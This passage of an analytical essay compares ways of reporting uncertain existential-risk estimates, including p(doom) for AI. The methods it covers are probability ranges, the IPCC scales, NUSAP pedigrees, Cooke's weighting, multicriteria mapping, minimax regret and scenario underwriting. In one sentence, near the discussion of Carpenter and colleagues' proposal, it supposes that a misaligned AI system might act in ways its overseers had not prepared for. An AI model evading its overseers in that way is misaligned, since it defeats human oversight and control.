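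Calculating expected deaths and ranking dangers require the most accurate estimates. An estimate that is 1,000 times too high makes the expected deaths 1,000 times too high. Cosmos Institute complains that people call p(doom) a rough heuristic when someone challenges it and then put it into calculations like these. This is a fair criticism of anyone who does both, but it doesn't follow that a figure which varies from 0 to 99% between speakers is about as useful as no figure, since a government can learn from the variation that it can't rely on any one speaker.

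The benefits that need only an explicit number also depend on people being able to ask about it. Karger says policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers, and easier to rely on analysts who can explain what is driving a forecast. Marcus quotes Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who worked through an estimate step by step and reached a 19% chance of doom. She advised her audience not to give the figure much attention, because she might change it the next day, and said research into what goes on inside AI systems could change one of the steps. Her listeners could dispute that step or work on it, but someone who later saw only her 19% figure could not.

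## Ways to report what is not known

Someone who sees only Katja Grace's 19% can't tell how far off she thinks it might be or how good her evidence is. Statisticians, climate scientists and scholars of science and technology studies have developed several ways to report that information with an estimate. Other methods compare the possible decisions directly, without an agreed probability.

### Ranges of probabilities

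The statistician Peter Walley set out the theory of imprecise probabilities in a 1991 book. In this theory, Anna's buying price of £10 for the "war" ticket is her lower probability, 10%, and her selling price of £40 is her upper probability, 40%. Every probability in that range fits what she knows, and she prefers one option to another only if it does better under all of them.

A range can be enough for a decision if all of it lies above or below the break-even probability. A ministry that could spend £1 billion to prevent a £200 billion disaster breaks even at a probability of 0.5%.

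| Officials' range | Expected loss prevented | Is spending £1 billion worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | £2 billion to £10 billion | Yes |
| 0.01% to 0.4% | £20 million to £800 million | No |
| 0.1% to 5% | £200 million to £10 billion | No answer |

Officials can't tell from a range of 0.1% to 5% whether to spend money on reducing the risk, because spending is the better choice at 5% and the worse one at 0.1%. A ministry that can't decide usually spends nothing, as it would if the estimate were low. It could decide by acting as if the highest probability in the range were correct, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but the evidence doesn't show that it should be that cautious.

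Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI between 1% and 50%, then sees evidence that is 11 times more probable if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Bayes' theorem moves the bottom of the range to 10% and the top to about 92%, so the range gets wider. If the range had covered everything between 0 and 100%, it would not have moved. A useful range therefore has to exclude some probabilities from the start, and choosing the limits takes judgement.

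### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reports how probable an outcome is separately from how well researchers understand it. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) explains that in the fourth assessment, "likelihood" concerned whether an outcome would occur, while "confidence" concerned whether the data, models or analyses were correct. One working group mostly used likelihood and another mixed the two, so the panel wanted common rules for its fifth assessment.

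*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides two scales for reporting uncertainty. The likelihood scale has seven terms, from "virtually certain" (99 to 100%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%). The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", which depend on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Confidence is not a probability, so a physicist can have very high confidence that an atom has a 50% chance of decaying within an hour.

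IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) to express a lack of knowledge. Scott Alexander thinks someone who knows nothing should say 50%. That may be reasonable for a private credence, but a minister who reads 50% in an official report will assume researchers had some evidence for it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues match the precision of a statement to what its writers know. Writers who understand a process poorly should describe the evidence and the level of agreement without giving a confidence level. If they know the order of magnitude, they can report that. They should give the probability of an event only if they have high or very high confidence. Under these rules, a 10-kilometre asteroid impact this century would probably be rated "exceptionally unlikely", with high confidence. Extinction by AI would probably be rated "limited evidence, low agreement" and given no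 probability.

The likelihood terms are too coarse for most existential risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in a million and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI, which is 3,800 times as high. But Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer exact probabilities where the information is good enough, so a panel could still report "one in a million" for the asteroid.

Mastrandrea and colleagues' advice on conditional findings would be more useful for AI. They suggest judging a cause and its effect separately, since researchers may be sure what would follow from an event without knowing whether it will happen. Researchers writing a report on AI could therefore state how confident they are that somebody will build a superintelligent system, and separately how confident they are about what would happen next. Mastrandrea and colleagues also want each author to write down their judgement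 privately before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge and then become overconfident.

The two scales have proved hard to use. *Confident, likely, or both?*, which examines three of the panel's later special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinction between them remains unclear. Government delegates also sometimes use the wording as a bargaining tool when they meet to adopt a report.

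### A figure with its pedigree

In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation that keeps the number and adds information about its quality. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. People normally quote the numeral and unit, and the spread is a margin of error. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL describes assessment as an expert judgement of the figure's reliability, and pedigree as a systematic review of the process that produced it.

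For example, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by AI. In NUSAP form, this estimate might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 3 |
| Unit | Per cent chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 (median of about 30 AI experts, 2022) |
| Spread | Most answers between 0.1% and near certainty |
| Assessment | Low reliability: superforecasters who heard the same arguments gave 0.38% |
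| Pedigree | 1, 1, 2, 1 (each out of 4) |

The pedigree scores are based on criteria that environmental researchers often use. The next table compares them with scores for the rate at which 10-kilometre asteroids hit the Earth. All the scores, like the assessment above, are illustrative judgements rather than published ratings.

| Criterion | Extinction by AI | Asteroid impact rate |
|---|---|---|
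| Did researchers measure the thing they wanted to know? | 1: they collected opinions about it | 3: they counted craters and nearby objects |
| How good are the data? | 1: educated guesses | 3: many observations, few of large impacts |
| How sound is the method? | 2: careful, but unproven for such events | 4: standard astronomy and geology |
| Has anyone checked the result? | 1: only through short-range questions about AI | 3: separate records roughly agree |

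The scores add up to 5 out of 16 for AI and 13 for asteroids, but the totals are best ignored, because a point for data may not matter as much as a point for method. The separate scores show why one figure deserves more trust than the other, which Ord's "1 in" format does not.

Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, tested the system in four case studies and found that it also worked for complex models and their assumptions. Analysts can plot each input by its effect on the result and its pedigree, then concentrate on inputs that are influential but have a poor pedigree. In Joseph Carlsmith's chain, raising the last step from 95% to 100% would multiply the final probability by only about 1.05, while raising either of his 40% steps to 100% would multiply it by 2.5. One of those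 steps is whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful. There is little direct evidence about that, so it would be a good input to examine first.

A journalist can still copy the 3 and leave out the rest of the notation, much as people quote Geoffrey Hinton's range without his remark about gut feelings. The notation is more useful inside a government department, where an analyst can refuse to pass on a numeral without its pedigree.

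### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Structured elicitation is meant to improve the estimate itself. In the Delphi technique, panel members answer anonymously, so junior members can contradict senior ones more easily. The facilitator runs further rounds until the answers stop changing much. That makes the result stable, but the whole panel may still share the same mistake.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the facilitator knows. For every quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight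 is the product of the two scores.

Suppose three experts each answer 20 questions. A well-calibrated expert should miss with about two of the 20 ranges. (The calibration scores assume that the true values are as often above the expert's median as below it, and that half the misses are on each side.)

| Expert | True values outside the range | Calibration score | Information score | Share of the weight |
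|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 52% |
| Slightly overconfident | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Very overconfident | 10 of 20 | 0.00014 | 3.0 | 0.02% |

A simple average would give the very overconfident expert a third of the weight. Cooke's method gives that expert almost none, because narrow ranges can't make up for being wrong half the time.

The method works well if the test questions resemble the real one. A volcanologist who gives good ranges for past eruptions will probably give good ranges for the next one. No test question resembles human extinction, so the choice of questions could decide the result. Weighting the 2022 tournament's participants by how well they forecast AI benchmarks would give the experts more influence and raise the combined estimate, while using the questions on hydrogen and carbon removal would favor the superforecasters and lower it.

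Beard and colleagues still recommend Delphi and similar methods, partly because people who study existential risk often quote estimates from badly applied methods when sounder ones exist. That is a good reason to prefer a careful panel's estimate to a guess, but the panel can still be badly wrong about an unprecedented event.

### Mapping a disagreement

Stirling argues that experts who disagree should often report their disagreement instead of negotiating one answer. He wants advice to be "plural and conditional", which means setting out several reasonable interpretations together with the assumptions behind each. In 1999 the food company Unilever paid him and his colleagues to try this with leading science advisers on genetically modified crops.

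One study used multicriteria mapping to compare several ways of growing a crop, such as organic farming or GM farming with monitoring. Each adviser chose the criteria, scored every option on each criterion under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and weighted the criteria by importance. For each adviser, an option's weighted scores add up to a range, from the pessimistic total to the optimistic one.

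In an invented example, two advisers score organic and GM farming out of 100. They agree on every score and disagree only about how much weight to give the environment and farm income. Organic farming gets 60 to 90 for the environment and 20 to 40 for farm income, while GM farming gets 30 to 80 for the environment and 70 to 90 for farm income.

| Adviser's weights | Organic | GM |
|---|---|---|
| 70% environment, 30% income | 48 to 75 | 42 to 83 |
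| 30% environment, 70% income | 32 to 55 | 58 to 87 |

The adviser who cares more about income prefers GM crops even on pessimistic assumptions, so better evidence about the environment within these limits would not change that adviser's mind. It could change the other adviser's mind, because the two ranges overlap. The map shows a minister which disagreement research might settle and which is about values. If the advisers had averaged their results, the minister would have seen a preference for GM crops without the reasons behind it.

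Stirling says civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" for making policy, but that when he presented them to the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, she immediately saw the value of having the alternatives laid out. This is his own account of one meeting, and her reaction doesn't show that the format made it easier to decide. His stronger example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which reports its members' differing recommendations and reasons but still sets a single interest rate.

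Reporting openly what is not known can also provoke hostility. Stirling sat on the British government's 2003 scientific review of GM crops, which discussed gaps in knowledge and divergent views and neither endorsed nor rejected the crops outright. He thinks this helped supporters and critics work together, because neither side had to win. He also reports that the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and that this approach had not been repeated when he wrote in 2010.

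Some work on AI also leaves out a combined probability. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes in words how far experts disagree about a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki trace how an initial failure might spread, escape intervention and become permanent. They require separate evidence for every stage and decline to estimate the probability of extinction. A government could use their analysis to look for stages where a safeguard would stop the failure from progressing, but not to decide whether to spend more on reducing risks from AI than on reducing risks from pandemics.

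### Choosing without an agreed probability

The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, so a government can use it to choose a policy without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the government can allow or restrict a new kind of AI, and the results, in billions of pounds, depend on whether the AI turns out to be safe.

| Policy | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
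|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +100 | −1,000 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Restrict | +20 | −50 | 80 | 0 | **80** |

If the AI is safe, a government that restricted it gains 20 when it could have gained 100, so its regret is 80. If the AI is dangerous, a government that allowed it loses 1,000 when it could have lost 50, so its regret is 950. Restricting has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule selects it.

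The calculation uses no probabilities, but it requires a value for every outcome. If the loss from dangerous AI were only 100, allowing it would have a maximum regret of 50 and would be the recommended option. The recommendation changes when that loss reaches 130. People who disagree about whether to count future lives, or about how bad a peaceful handover to machines would be, will therefore disagree about regret.

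When there are two policies and two states, and each policy is better in one state, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value with the states treated as equally likely. A government that uses the rule to avoid guessing a probability therefore acts as if it had guessed 50%. In this example, someone maximising expected value would restrict the AI only if they thought the chance of danger was above about 7.8% (80 ÷ 1,030). Someone who put it at 3% would allow the AI, while a government using minimax regret would restrict it.

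The choice can also depend on policies that nobody would adopt. Suppose an official adds a crash programme that would gain 1,200 if the AI is safe and lose 2,000 if it is dangerous. The best result if the AI is safe is now 1,200, so the largest regret rises to 1,180 for restricting the AI and 1,100 for allowing it. The largest regret for the crash programme is 1,950. The rule now selects allowing the AI, even though the only change was to add an option that the rule rejects.

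Whoever applies the rule must also decide which states to include. If they include every imaginable catastrophe, a one-in-a-trillion danger influences the result as much as a likely one. Excluding that danger because it is too improbable to matter requires a judgement about its probability.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a less mechanical approach, robust decision making. An analyst tests a policy in many scenarios, often thousands, and looks for what the failures have in common, then changes the policy to address those failures and tests it again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably in most scenarios, even if it is not the best in any of them. Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend giving governments information that supports such decisions.

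In the example, the analyst might propose allowing the AI but giving officials the power to stop it if tests show danger. If that policy gained 80 in the safe state and lost 90 in the dangerous one, its largest regret compared with the original options would be only 40. It would also satisfy a government that could accept losses of up to 100. But the loss of 90 assumes that officials would notice the danger and stop the AI in time, and people disagree about whether they would. The method can show that a policy depends on this assumption, but not whether the assumption is true.

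### Scenario writers, underwriters and the EU AI Act

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed story about a possible AI disaster, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency publishes the story with the estimates, updates its total and starts again. Keeping the two jobs separate lets the underwriters tell the agency when a frightening story has almost no chance of coming true.

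American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme asks them to estimate their losses from imagined attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. But the programme mainly covers losses, so it is a weaker precedent for estimating how often a kind of attack that has never happened would occur.

In the simplest form of Carpenter and colleagues' model, each imagined disaster adds its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss to the expected yearly loss. A disaster that underwriters expect once every 200 years, with an average loss of £40 billion, adds £200 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst misses by not taking part. An analyst who notices only 30% of this risk would put it at £60 million a year, £140 million too low.

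But they measure this error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the disaster were a tenth as likely, the true figure would be £20 million, and the analyst who skipped the exercise would be closer to it. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious underwriters could overestimate a danger and prompt an unjustified ban. Their basic model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out, but a vivid story may push every underwriter's estimate in the same direction. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a higher probability when the question mentioned a cause.

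The exercise can help people imagine some dangers they had not thought of, but the total still excludes the rest. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. They also suggest keeping some stories secret, because a misaligned AI system might choose actions that its overseers had not prepared for.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much room this definition leaves for interpretation. For example, suppose a chatbot has a one in a million chance of seriously harming a user in any conversation, and holds ten million conversations a year. Its maker can truthfully report a risk of one in a million. But if the conversations are independent, the chance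 that it seriously harms at least one user during the year is 99.995%.

Companies assess some of these risks themselves, so they have a reason to choose the definition that makes them look better. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A company might even collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would make it harder for a company to report only the most favorable one.

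Severity can be hard to express in money. The European Commission has said that it could not do this for the impact on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms from less to more serious instead. This avoids putting a price on rights such as free speech, but a ranking alone can't show whether a 1% chance of a very serious harm is worse than a 10% chance of a milder one.

They argue that the Act partly avoids this problem because a regulator first decides which harms are serious enough to matter and only then considers how probable they are. For example, the Act bans police, with some exceptions, from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, and the ban does not depend on an estimate of the probability of harm. Applied to existential risk, the same approach would justify examining AI without relying on anyone's p(doom). It would also justify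 examining asteroids, and the regulator would then need some idea of the probabilities to decide how much attention to give each.

### Comparing dangers

Beard and colleagues accept that mapping several possible futures is useful, but think that people working to reduce existential risk also need numbers to set priorities and to judge technologies that could reduce one danger while increasing another. This is the main reply from people who defend numerical estimates.

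Governments have to compare dangers, but they can often do so without single numbers. The following table shows Ord's estimates with the margin of error he suggests, a factor of three, and with a factor of ten.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% to 30% | 1% to 100% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 1% to 10% | 0.3% to 33% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.3% | 0.01% to 1% |
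| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | 0.00003% to 0.0003% | 0.00001% to 0.001% |

With a factor of three, the ranges for AI and engineered pandemics overlap, so they don't show which is the greater danger. Both still rank above nuclear war, which ranks above asteroids. With a factor of ten, the range for nuclear war overlaps with the one for pandemics and just touches the one for AI, while asteroids still come last. The ranges therefore support a partial ranking. Where they overlap, Ord's single figures are more precise than his knowledge.

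| Format | What it adds to a single number | Can it rank dangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | How far the estimate might be wrong | Yes, where the ranges don't overlap |
| Likelihood and confidence | How good the evidence is | Poorly: the least understood dangers get no likelihood |
| NUSAP | How people produced the figure | Yes, with a warning about weak figures |
| Cooke's method | How well each expert did on test questions | Yes, if the questions are relevant |
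| Multicriteria mapping | Why people disagree | Separately for each participant |
| Minimax regret | What a wrong choice would cost | No: it ranks policies |

A government could not decide how to divide its budget from a ranking of dangers alone, even a complete one, because the decision also depends on how much the money would reduce each risk. Suppose £100 million would reduce the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth, or the risk from AI by a hundredth. On Ord's figures, spending it on pandemics would lower the total risk by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for AI. The money should then go to pandemics, although he thinks AI is three times as dangerous.
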